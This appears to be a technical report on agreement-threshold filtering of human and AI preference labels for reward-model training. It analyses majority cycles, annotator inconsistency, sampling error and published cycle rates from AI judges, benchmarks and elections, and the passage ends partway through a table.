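| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Trained annotators |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5, of which 3 are kept | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
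| Community Alignment | At least 10, on 2,582 prompts | 3,603 people in five countries |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | Reward models |

With one label per pair, agreement is always 100%, so filtering by agreement removes nothing, whatever the threshold. Image datasets can have more labels. For example, *HPSv3* (2025) had 9 to 19 experts score each image and set an agreement threshold of 0.9.

Some large datasets have no panel. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million comparisons of long answers, mostly from a source that infers preferences from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred over another if it appeared later and still has a higher score. Nobody knows how many readers compared the two, so there is no agreement share to filter on.

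Published labels can also agree more than the annotators did. For each pair, Wang and colleagues keep the three labels that agree most, then drop the pair if those three still differ widely. If three of five annotators prefer A and two prefer B, the three remaining labels may all favor A, which turns a 60% majority into unanimity. The filtered dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports only 0.39 for the unfiltered labels of the dataset's predecessor, HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately instead of comparing the two, so filtering probably explains only part of the gap. Still, a developer who wants to apply a threshold needs the raw labels.

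### Unanimous labels can form a cycle

Suppose each member of Condorcet's trio judges a different pair of responses. The annotator who ranks the responses ABC compares A with B, the one who ranks them BCA compares B with C, and the one who ranks them CAB compares C with A. The labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, which form a cycle even though every annotator is consistent. No agreement threshold removes this cycle, because each label comes from a single annotator and so has 100% agreement.

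The counting argument fails here because it relies on each annotator having to oppose at least one link, and an annotator who sees only one pair never has to. Extra labels from like-minded people don't help. Ten annotators of each type would produce the same cycle, with ten unanimous votes on every link. A cycle doesn't require a malicious assignment either, since the three labels form one a third of the time when each pair goes to a randomly chosen member of the trio.

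Partial overlap between panels gives a partial guarantee. Suppose h people judge each pair, and c of them judge every pair. Each of those c people opposes at least one link of any cycle, so a cycle through m responses receives at least c opposing votes in total. At least one link then has c/m or more of them, which limits its support to

1 − c/(mh)

With full overlap, the threshold is the usual (m − 1)/m for m responses. If only half of each panel judges every pair, the threshold for three responses rises from 66.7% to 83.3%, and a panel of ten needs nine votes instead of seven. With no overlap, the threshold is 100%.

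This matters because the choice of annotator can decide the label. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In the samples of these disagreements that they examined, more than 75% involved things like verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, where people can reasonably want different answers.

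In PRISM, one person supplies all the labels on a prompt, so any cycle within that prompt would come from that person's preferences alone. But in a cycle across near-identical prompts, each preference can come from a different person.

Random assignment solves the problem when panels are large. If every pair goes to a fresh random sample from the same population, the agreement shares all estimate that population's shares, and the theorems apply to those. But annotation companies don't always assign work this way. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and another supplied those for multilingual prompts. The second vendor's annotators more often marked a response as only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest vendor training may be one reason, though the prompts also differed.

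### Ties and best-of-four choices

Even when the same people judge every pair, leaving out ties can undo the guarantee. About 26% of MultiPref's annotations are ties, and both *ResponseRank* and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* leave them out. Each pair's agreement share then includes only the people who saw a difference, and they may not be the same people for every pair.

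Suppose one annotator clearly prefers A to B, a second clearly prefers B to C, and a third clearly prefers C to A, and each calls the other two pairs ties. All three have judged every pair, and none has contradicted themselves. If the developer drops the ties, each pair has one label left, so agreement is unanimous on every pair and the preferences form a cycle. If the ties stay in the denominator, each preference has one vote out of three, and any threshold of at least one half removes it.

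Community Alignment asks annotators to pick the best of four responses, so each annotator judges only the three pairs that include their pick and leaves the other three unjudged. The labels on A against B therefore come only from people who picked one of those two, and A wins if more people picked A. Since the number of picks ranks all four responses, these labels can't form a cycle on a single prompt at any threshold.

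That results from the format, though, and isn't evidence about people's full preferences. If four of ten annotators pick A, three pick B and three pick C, A beats B in the data by four votes to three. But the people who picked C may all prefer B to A, in which case six of the ten prefer B. The labels would contain no contradiction, but a reward model trained on them would then learn the wrong majority preference.

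PersonalLLM satisfies the first two assumptions by design. The same reward models score every response, and each model's scores can't contain a cycle. Human annotators could meet the same conditions by ranking all the responses to a prompt in one sitting, though each person would have to read more.

### A higher threshold for cyclic annotators

Now suppose that everyone judges every pair, but a share e of the annotators have cyclic preferences. (This e is unrelated to the constant in the 1 − 1/e rule.) In the worst case, these annotators support all m links of the same cycle. The rest support at most m − 1, as before, so the total support for the links is

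s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m ≤ em + (1 − e)(m − 1) = m − (1 − e)

Dividing by m gives the threshold that rules out every cycle:

t = 1 − (1 − e)/m

With three responses and 10% cyclic annotators, the threshold is 1 − 0.9/3, or 70%. No lower threshold rules out cycles. If the other 90% split evenly among Condorcet's three rankings, each preference in the cycle is shared by 60% of the panel from that group and 10% from the cyclic annotators, for a total of 70%.

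| Share of cyclic annotators (e) | 3 responses | 4 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 88.9% |
| 5% | 68.3% | 76.3% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

The correction can raise the threshold by one vote. Ten annotators judging three responses need seven votes if all are consistent, but eight if one of them is cyclic. On smaller panels the threshold often stays the same. Three annotators must already be unanimous, and unanimity works as long as at least one of them is consistent, because that person must oppose some link in any cycle. Annotators who are cyclic in the opposite direction do no harm, since they oppose every link.

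The same adjustment works for preferences that vary along d dimensions, with d + 1 in place of m. The earlier correction to the 64% rule, for a minority with arbitrary preferences, already covers annotators whose preferences are cyclic.

### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

None of these sources measures e directly, but several measure whether people repeat their own judgments. The closest to a preference comparison is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to their own ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called the response much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%)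 when they had called it slightly better.

The 68% figure comes from only ten people, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change. Taken at face value, it matches an independent 20% chance of each label going against the person's settled preference, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Someone with that error rate who judged the three pairs among A, B and C separately would produce a cycle 16% of the time.

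Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at scores instead of comparisons. They searched two datasets for pairs of ratings that the same person gave on similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate how good a response is, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent, but these ratings came from 100 annotators and covered only seven pairs of prompts.

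The PRISM figure is uncertain. A robustness check in the same paper, using a much wider pool of pairs at the same similarity cutoff, gives 24,138 of 43,933, or 54.9%. If that pool matches prompts but not responses, many of the differences could be justified, because good and bad answers to the same question deserve different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response from the same model twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a simple greeting 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning ratings with no real preference behind them, and 14 as preferences that people had made up on the spot. Because they selected only cases where the ratings differed, we can't use this sample to estimate how often exact repeats disagree.

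If each annotator scores every response once and the developer derives the comparisons from those scores, each annotator's comparisons will be consistent, however arbitrary the scores. Instability can create cycles in an annotator's comparisons only when the annotator judges the pairs separately and their standards change along the way.

Careful annotators can give stable ratings on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the same pairs of responses again after a long delay and in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. But they were rating how similar the two responses were, which may be easier to judge consistently than which one is better.

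### Are people cyclic or only changeable?

A high rate of contradictions doesn't by itself require a much higher threshold. If the errors are independent, they push every agreement share toward 50%. With a 20% error rate, a preference held by two-thirds of a large population would appear to have 60% support. The two-thirds majorities in Condorcet's cycle would then fall below a 64% threshold, even though many individuals would have given cyclic labels. Errors are dangerous when they lead many annotators to give labels that form the same cycle. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have such cyclic preferences.

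The classic evidence comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble had a slightly better chance of winning than the one before, but a slightly smaller prize. Some students chose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbors in the series, because the difference in chances was hard to notice, but chose the safer gamble when the two came from opposite ends, where the difference was obvious. Their most frequent choices therefore formed a cycle. Tversky had picked eight students out of eighteen in a preliminary session because they seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such people exist but not how common they are.

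Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies. They argued that a cycle in someone's most frequent choices doesn't prove that the person ever held a cyclic preference, since they might always have a consistent ranking but change it from time to time. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's problem, with one person's rankings at different times in place of different voters' rankings. If someone always has some ranking, the frequencies with which they choose A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 200%, so choosing each 65% of the time is compatible with changing rankings but choosing each 70% of the time is not. By this standard, many of the studies that seemed to show cyclic preferences were consistent with transitive ones.

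*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, which matters when models replace human annotators. It attributes their apparent preference cycles to switching among several coherent rankings, rather than to the usual explanation of noise around a single ranking.

For annotation, the distinction matters less than it does in psychology. A person who uses a different ranking for each comparison among A, B and C can give cyclic labels even if their preferences were never cyclic at any one moment. Developers need to know whether different annotators' cycles will run in the same direction. Tversky's mechanism suggests that they could. Each answer in a series might be a little more detailed and a little less accurate than the last. If most annotators overlook the small losses of accuracy but notice the large one between the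 first answer and the last, they will all produce the same cycle. Then e is close to 1, and the corrected threshold is close to 100%.

PluriHarms has a little evidence of shared errors. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. For two pairs, the average rating barely changed with the wording. For the third, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, it fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Individual mistakes would mostly cancel in an average over 91 people, so the wording must have pushed many of them the same way. This makes it risky to assume that errors are independent, although the result is a shift in ratings and not a preference cycle.

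### What three or five labels say about a population

If a fixed panel judges every pair, the counting bound applies directly to that panel, and nothing has to be estimated. Sampling error matters when a different sample judges each pair, when the guarantee has to cover people who gave no labels, or when the developer relies on the 64% rule, which describes a large population.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* treats the labels on a pair as random draws from a population, so the number favoring A follows a binomial distribution. Suppose every level of true support for A from 0 to 100% is equally likely before we see any labels. If all n labels then favor A, the chance that A's true support is below t is t^(n+1).

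| Unanimous labels | Chance that true support is below 63.2% | Below 66.7% | Below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 16.0% | 19.8% | 31.6% |
| 4 of 4 | 10.1% | 13.2% | 23.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 6.4% | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Assuming a uniform prior, there is about a 20% chance that fewer than two-thirds of the population agree with three matching labels, and about a 9% chance with five. The chance is higher for pairs of similar responses, where true support is more likely to be near 50% than a uniform prior assumes.

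A stricter approach is to require that a pair whose true support is exactly at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. Five labels can't meet this standard for a 64% threshold even if they all agree, since 0.64⁵ is 10.7%. A 64% threshold needs at least seven unanimous labels, and a 75% threshold needs at least eleven. Community Alignment's minimum of ten labels per prompt is large for the field, but it is one short of what a 75% threshold needs.

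Requiring unanimity from a small panel also rejects many pairs that have enough support. A useful test should pass most of these pairs, and the number of labels it needs depends on how far their support is above the threshold. In the next table, the 5% limit still applies, and pairs with the stated support must also pass at least 80% of the time.

| True support | Labels for a 64% threshold | Labels for a 75% threshold |
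|---|---|---|
| 5 points above the threshold | About 560 | About 440 |
| 10 points above | About 135 | About 105 |
| 20 points above | About 30 | Just over 20 |

The share in the sample also has to be well above the threshold. Out of 100 labels, about 73 must agree to show that support exceeds 64%, and about 83 to show that it exceeds 75%.

All of these calculations assume that the panel is a random sample of the right population. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five to see how much the choice of annotators matters. They divided the PluriHarms annotators by how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme. Greater variation doesn't necessarily mean inconsistency, because some prompts on a theme are more harmful than others. Drawing panels only from the half whose ratings varied less changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 17 prompts, and drawing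 only from the other half changed it for 11. Adding more labels from the same unrepresentative half would not have corrected these verdicts.

Sparse labels can also hide the kind of disagreement among annotators. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. So for a fixed number of labels, it can be better to ask fewer people more questions, which also increases the overlap between panels.

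### Testing many pairs at once

A 5% error rate for each pair leaves a much higher chance of at least one error across a whole prompt. If a prompt has four responses, and all six pairs have support exactly at the threshold and independent errors, the chance that at least one pair wrongly passes is 26%. With nine responses and 36 pairs, it is 84%. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the pairs. For four responses, this raises the number of unanimous labels needed to pass a pair from seven to eleven for a 64% threshold, and from eleven to seventeen for a 75% threshold.

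Over a whole dataset, the damage depends on how many pairs split people almost evenly. Suppose people are evenly divided on half the pairs, and 90% agree on the other half. A filter that requires three matching labels passes a quarter of the even pairs and 73% of the clear ones. About a quarter of the surviving comparisons would then have a random winner. With five matching labels the proportion drops to about 10%, and with ten it is below 1%.

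Avoiding cycles is easier than getting every pair right. When the threshold is high enough for the population, the pairs whose true support exceeds it contain no cycle, so a recorded cycle must include at least one pair that passed by luck. Often more than one must. In a population split equally among Condorcet's three rankings, each pair in the cycle has two-thirds support, and if a separate random panel judges each pair, all three must pass by luck. A filter that requires three matching labels then records a cycle on 2.6% of such prompts, and one that requires five does so on 0.2%. If the same three consistent people judge all three pairs, a filter that requires them all to agree never records a cycle.

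## How often do cycles occur in annotation data?

There seems to be no published figure for how often several people comparing the same AI responses produce a majority cycle. The closest measurements come from single AI judges, from benchmarks that treat performance metrics as voters, and from elections. AI judges contradict themselves on between 1% and 15% of the triples researchers test, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers count. Large electorates produce cycles in fewer than 1% of three-candidate contests. In the one cycle with published vote counts, the smallest majority was 50.1%.

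Researchers use the word "cycle" for three things. One judge, human or AI, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group can do the same by majority vote, even when each member's preferences are consistent. And a researcher can construct a cycle by using a different criterion for each pair, such as honesty for A and B, truthfulness for B and C, and helpfulness for C and A. An agreement threshold is meant to prevent majority cycles, so rates of the other two kinds are at best indirect evidence of how often majority cycles occur.

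### AI judges that contradict themselves

An AI judge is a language model that picks the better of two responses. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested four of them on SummEval, a collection of articles with machine-written summaries. The test used 30 articles and eight summaries of each. Each judge compared every pair of summaries three times and had to answer A or B, so there were no ties.

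The eight summaries of each article form 56 triples, or 1,680 per judge across the 30 articles. When the judges compared summaries for coherence, 0.8% of triples were cyclic for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.4% for GPT-4o mini, 2.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1. Random choices would make 25% of triples cyclic on average.

The same results look much worse if we count articles. Between 33% and 50% of the articles had at least one cycle on coherence, and for Llama the figure rose to 67% on fluency. Llama's coherence result is about what we'd expect if its cycles were spread randomly. With 56 triples per article and a 0.8% cycle rate, about 36% of articles would have at least one. Mistral's cycles were more concentrated. Only half of the articles had one, compared with the roughly 90% we'd expect if they were spread randomly. In Mistral's worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic.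 Choosing preferences by coin flip would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20. Gupta and Kumar note that the bad cases are typically articles whose summaries differ only subtly in quality.

Preference datasets usually have fewer responses per prompt than this. Four responses form only four triples, so at these coherence rates, at most 3% to 16% of prompts would contain a cycle.

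Jahan and colleagues found higher rates in LFQA-HP-1M, the collection of long answers described earlier. On questions with at least three answers, the rates of transitivity violations were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. But they class some triples as not testable. Their test first compares A with B and B with C, and if B wins both, no cycle is possible whatever the result between C and A.

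This could inflate the percentages a good deal. A judge with a cycle always produces a chain through B, but a judge with a consistent ranking produces one only when B is its middle choice, which happens a third of the time if the labels are arbitrary. If the percentages exclude triples without such a chain, they exclude two-thirds of the consistent triples and none of the cyclic ones. Over all triples, the rates would then be about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%, not far from those on SummEval.

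Most of the dataset's human labels can't be used to measure a human cycle rate for comparison with these. The labels follow comment scores, and preferences that always run from higher scores to lower ones can't form a cycle. The measured rate would be zero whether or not readers' preferences contain cycles.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two Llama 3 models as judges on UltraFeedback. They varied the order of the responses and recorded a violation whenever a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples for the 8B model and 7.6% for the 70B model. When the models judged only instruction following, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. A tie between A and C also counts as a violation, and the main experiments allowed ties, so some of these violations may not be cycles. They name HelpSteer2 as a second dataset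 but report no rate for it. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so it has no triples to test.

| Data | AI judge | Reported rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (coherence) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | Cycles among all triples, no ties |
| SummEval (coherence) | GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | Same |
| SummEval (coherence) | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | Same |
| SummEval (coherence) | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | Same |
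| LFQA-HP-1M | GPT-4o | 4.7% | Cycles, with a separate class for untestable triples |
| LFQA-HP-1M | Llama 4 | 12.2% | Same |
| LFQA-HP-1M | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | Same |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | A over B over C without A over C, possibly including ties |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | Same |

The "non-transitivity ratio" in *TrustJudge* (2025) is even harder to compare because it includes violations that involve ties. It counts a violation when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C, or when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. Neither pattern is a cycle, and a reward model can agree with every strict preference in both. The ratio can also apply to sets of four or more responses, and one violation is enough to count the whole set.

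*Who can we trust?* (2026) also measured cycles on SummEval and found that how often they occurred varied widely between judge models and between aspects of quality. Its method for combining several judges estimates how reliable each one is, and the judges it rated less reliable tended to have more cycles.

All the judges in the table are older models. Today's strongest models may do better, but newer models still have the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, by having them repeatedly compare every pair among 50 items. The models did this for jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

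The paper measures a stricter property than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 75% of the time, it has a shortfall of five points but no cycle. With the wording and order of the question held fixed, the average shortfall beyond what sampling noise would explain was 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 1.1 points for Gemma 4 31B on city populations. These shortfalls can't be converted into a cycle rate. The paper also shows one complete cycle. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

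Questions about city populations have correct answers, so conflicting values can't explain the inconsistency there. It must come from something else, such as patchy knowledge. A cycle from an AI judge is therefore not by itself evidence that the responses involve a real conflict of tastes.

### Cycles made by switching criteria

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used UltraFeedback's separate ratings to construct artificial cycles like those in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They built four datasets from the ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In one dataset, they compared the first pair of responses on honesty, the second on truthfulness and the third on helpfulness. They kept only the triples in which these comparisons formed a cycle, a few hundred for each dataset.

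Suppose three responses have these ratings:

| Response | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. This cycle appears only because each comparison uses a different criterion, and nobody preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A overall. The ratings on any one criterion are scores, which can't form a cycle. Summing the three ratings gives C 12 points and A and B 11 each, so the total scores don't form one either.

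Switching criteria between comparisons produces cycles easily. If the three criteria were unrelated and there were no ties, one triple in eight would cycle in the chosen direction. Only those triples are kept, so the cycle rate in the finished dataset is 100%, whatever it was in the original. The datasets are a fair test of whether a model can represent a cycle, which was Zhang and colleagues' purpose. A developer can't use them to estimate how many cycles to expect, because the number depends on a rule for choosing criteria that no annotator followed.

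### Metrics as voters

When every criterion votes on every pair, the result can be a majority cycle of the kind Condorcet described. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Arrow* using HELM MMLU, which records how language models perform on test questions in 57 subjects. Each metric ranks the models, and one model beats another if more metrics favor it. On formal logic, for example, the order from best to worst is GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by speed, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by brevity. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two votes to one.

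Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects (89%), but they searched many combinations in each subject and needed only one to be cyclic. They tried every set of three metrics out of six with every set of three models for which those metrics were available, which makes about 30,000 combinations with 22 models. If only one combination in ten thousand were cyclic, a subject would still have about three cycles on average. The team also treated near-ties as abstentions, which can leave a link with a single vote in its favor and none against.

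In a separate test in the same paper, Gordienko and colleagues measured how often cycles occur. They fixed 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics in advance and checked each combination on every subject, breaking ties so that every metric had a strict ranking. With three models and three metrics, 1.7% of cases were cyclic, compared with 5.6% for random rankings. With nine models and three metrics, 20% had at least one cycle, compared with 86% for random rankings.

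These averages combine sets of metrics with very different cycle rates. Sets of three accuracy metrics never produced a cycle. Sets of two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, such as speed or length, produced one in 0.06% of cases, and sets of one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics in 19%. When two of the three voters nearly agree, they form a majority on almost every comparison, so cycles become common only when all three rank the options differently. The other benchmarks in the paper fit this pattern. With accuracy and two measures of robustness as voters, 12 of 63 datasets had a cycle among six classifiers. With accuracy, training time and prediction time, 40 of 80 datasets had one among seven.

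On most prompts, annotators probably agree and disagree much like the accuracy metrics, since they all dislike wrong or unhelpful answers. When all the answers are acceptable and people differ over what else matters, they may be more like the combination of accuracy, speed and length. But metrics are fixed measurements, and there is no reason to expect the 1.7% or 19% to apply to people.

### Rankings and elections

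Datasets in which many people compare the same options give better evidence about people. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) counts three-way cycles in several such datasets. The reported rate divides this count by twice the number of triples, because a triple can cycle in either direction. Since each triple can cycle in only one direction at a time, the share of triples that are cyclic is double the reported rate.

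Data on ten kinds of sushi, with about 2,200 comparisons per pair, contained no cycles. For an election with 16 candidates and about 370 comparisons per pair, the reported rate was 0.44%, which corresponds to about five cyclic triples out of 560, or 0.9%. For 100 jokes in the Jester dataset, with about 180 comparisons per pair, the reported rate was 1.77%, which corresponds to 3.5% of triples.

Their highest figure for preferences, 26.87% for a larger set of 100 kinds of sushi, can't be right as described. When every pair has a winner, at most 25.8% of triples among 100 options can be cyclic, and their denominator is twice the number of triples, so the figure could be at most 12.9%. That dataset had only about five comparisons per pair, so it may well contain many chance cycles, but the percentage is unusable. The 0.19% for MovieLens, a set of film ratings, has a different problem. At least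 nine-tenths of its film pairs have no data, because it has 1,682 films and only about 140,000 comparisons.

Cycles are less common in elections. Among 883 three-candidate contests drawn from 84 ranked-ballot elections of the Electoral Reform Society, each with between 350 and 1,957 voters, 0.7% had a cycle. The American National Election Studies asked people to rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer" between 1970 and 2004, and 0.4% of the contests built from those ratings had a cycle. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis City Council.

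An older survey of 37 studies found a much higher rate, with 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. This is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without.

Panels of annotators are much smaller than any of these electorates, and cycles are much more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs a free online voting service, examined 10,354 nonpolitical polls held on it. Cycles occurred in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The first group includes the other two, so the rate for polls with 10 to 99 votes must be higher than 17%. We would expect cycles to become rarer as votes increase if most cycles are accidents of who happened to vote. The polls also resemble annotation more than public elections do, because small groups often use them to choose among similar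 options. But the 17% is the share of polls with a cycle, and a poll with many options has many triples, so the share of triples that form a cycle must be lower.

### The missing figure for human annotators

To measure majority cycles in annotation, researchers need prompts with at least three responses and several people who judge every pair. Existing datasets come close but lack something:

- MT-Bench has 80 questions with six responses each, hence 1,200 pairs. It has 1,689 human judgments of the first turn of conversation, or about 1.4 per pair, so most pairs have no majority to speak of.
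- The joke comparisons in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* come from a dataset with five annotators per pair. But it has 4,030 jokes, and each appears in only 14 pairs. If the pairs were chosen at random, only about 370 of the 11 billion possible triples would have all three comparisons.
- Community Alignment has at least ten annotators on some prompts, but its best-of-four format can't show a cycle.

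SummEval is the most promising dataset. Besides the AI judgments that Gupta and Kumar collected, it has scores from three human annotators for 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. Gupta and Kumar averaged the three scores, and averages can't form a cycle, but majority preferences based on the separate scores could. If the same three people scored all the summaries of an article, a researcher could compute these preferences for 56,000 triples of summaries on each aspect of quality. Ties would be common on a five-point scale, so the result would depend on how the researcher handled them.

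Theoretical work on AI feedback has the same gap. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become nearly certain as responses are added, but to show that cycles happen in practice they cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard about voters in Denmark.

Without data, a reasonable guess is that a panel of three consistent annotators would produce cycles in fewer than 5.6% of triples, the rate for random rankings. Shared standards should lower the rate, as they did for the metrics. It could approach 5.6% on prompts where the responses are nearly interchangeable, and exceed 5.6% where people fall into three camps. Annotators who contradict themselves would add more cycles.

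### How strong is the weakest link?

A cycle is removed when support for its weakest link is below the threshold, so that support matters more than how often cycles occur. For example, a 53% threshold would remove every cycle from a dataset where 5% of prompts have cycles and every weakest link has 52% support. It would remove none if only 0.5% of prompts had cycles but their weakest links had 66% support.

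For small panels, we can largely work out this support without any data. The weakest link of a three-way majority cycle has more than half the votes and at most two-thirds, which leaves few possibilities when the same consistent annotators judge every pair:

| Annotators | Possible votes for the weakest link | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 4 | No cycle possible | – |
| 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 7 | 4 | 57.1% |
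| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 11 to 13 | 55% to 65% |
| 100 | 51 to 66 | 51% to 66% |

With five annotators, requiring more than 60% support removes every three-way cycle, because three votes no longer pass. With three annotators, any threshold below two-thirds removes none of them. If none of the three abstains, every link in a three-way cycle must have exactly two votes out of three, so 66.7% support is not a sign of strong disagreement in the population. The same applies to the cycles that Gordienko and colleagues found with three metrics and no abstentions.

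An agreement threshold can't be relied on to rule out cycles when all the answers come from one AI judge. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, its preferences can form a cycle in which each one has 100% support, and repeating the questions won't lower that support. For a threshold to work on AI feedback, developers need several judges that don't share the same cycle.

Measuring how strong a cycle's links are in a population requires a large group, and the majorities in the few documented cases are very narrow. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, voters preferred Manigo to Hutchinson, Hutchinson to Resnick and Resnick to Manigo. The first majority was 11,370 to 11,322, or 50.1%, so a threshold of 50.2% would have broken the cycle. The margins in Minneapolis were also narrow. In the Australian seat of Prahran in 2014, the Liberal candidate would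 have beaten Labor by 25 votes, but the cycle is partly a guess because nobody counted Labor directly against the Greens.

The cycles in these three elections look like what chance should produce, since a majority that arises by luck among 1,000 voters will rarely exceed 54%. Three equal camps would instead keep support near two-thirds in every pairwise comparison in the cycle, and none of these elections fits that pattern. However, voters choosing among politicians tend to line up along a left–right axis, which makes cycles less likely, and answers to a chatbot prompt may have no such axis.

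## What does a threshold discard, and does training gain from it?

On a panel of three annotators, any threshold of two-thirds or more requires unanimity, which usually discards about half of the comparisons. Many of those comparisons reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes. In training experiments, such filters have produced small gains at best, and sometimes losses. No published experiment seems to measure the effect of removing cycles alone.

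### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose three annotators each choose one of two responses. If they are unanimous, any two of them agree. If they split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees. So if a share u of comparisons is unanimous, the rate a at which two annotators agree is

a = u + (1 − u)/3

and therefore

u = (3a − 1)/2

If each comparison has three annotators, a unanimity rule keeps about 60% of comparisons when pairs of annotators agree 73% of the time, and about 45% when they agree 63% of the time. It would still keep 25% if the annotators answered at random, with pairs agreeing half the time.

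The formula is exact, as a small study shows. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), two panels of three people each compared 75 pairs of recorded sessions with AI agents. Any two members agreed, on average, 72.4% of the time in the first panel and 62.7% in the second. From these rates, the formula gives unanimity of 58.7% and 44.0%, matching the observed 44 and 33 pairs out of 75.

If annotators can also declare a tie, all three can give different answers. The unanimous share is then (3a − 1 + z)/2, where z is the share of comparisons with three different answers. Some unanimous comparisons will be ties, which have no winner for a reward model to learn from.

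### What four thresholds keep

The next table applies the thresholds from earlier sections to published data. Besides Chang and colleagues' two panels, it uses three sources:

- Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite agreement rates for a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Two people agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest and 72% overall. The table shows what a panel of three would keep at those rates.
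- The disagreement rates for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that Zhang and colleagues report in *Diverging Preferences* do not count cases where every preference was slight, so a strict unanimity rule could discard more than the table shows.
- *RA-DPO* (2026) uses texts that six people labeled for sexism. About 12% of them split three to three. The half with the most agreement is 65% unanimous and otherwise five to one, so about a third of all the texts have unanimous labels.

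| Data | Annotators | 64% | 67% | 75% | Unanimous only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent sessions, first panel | 3 | 100% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
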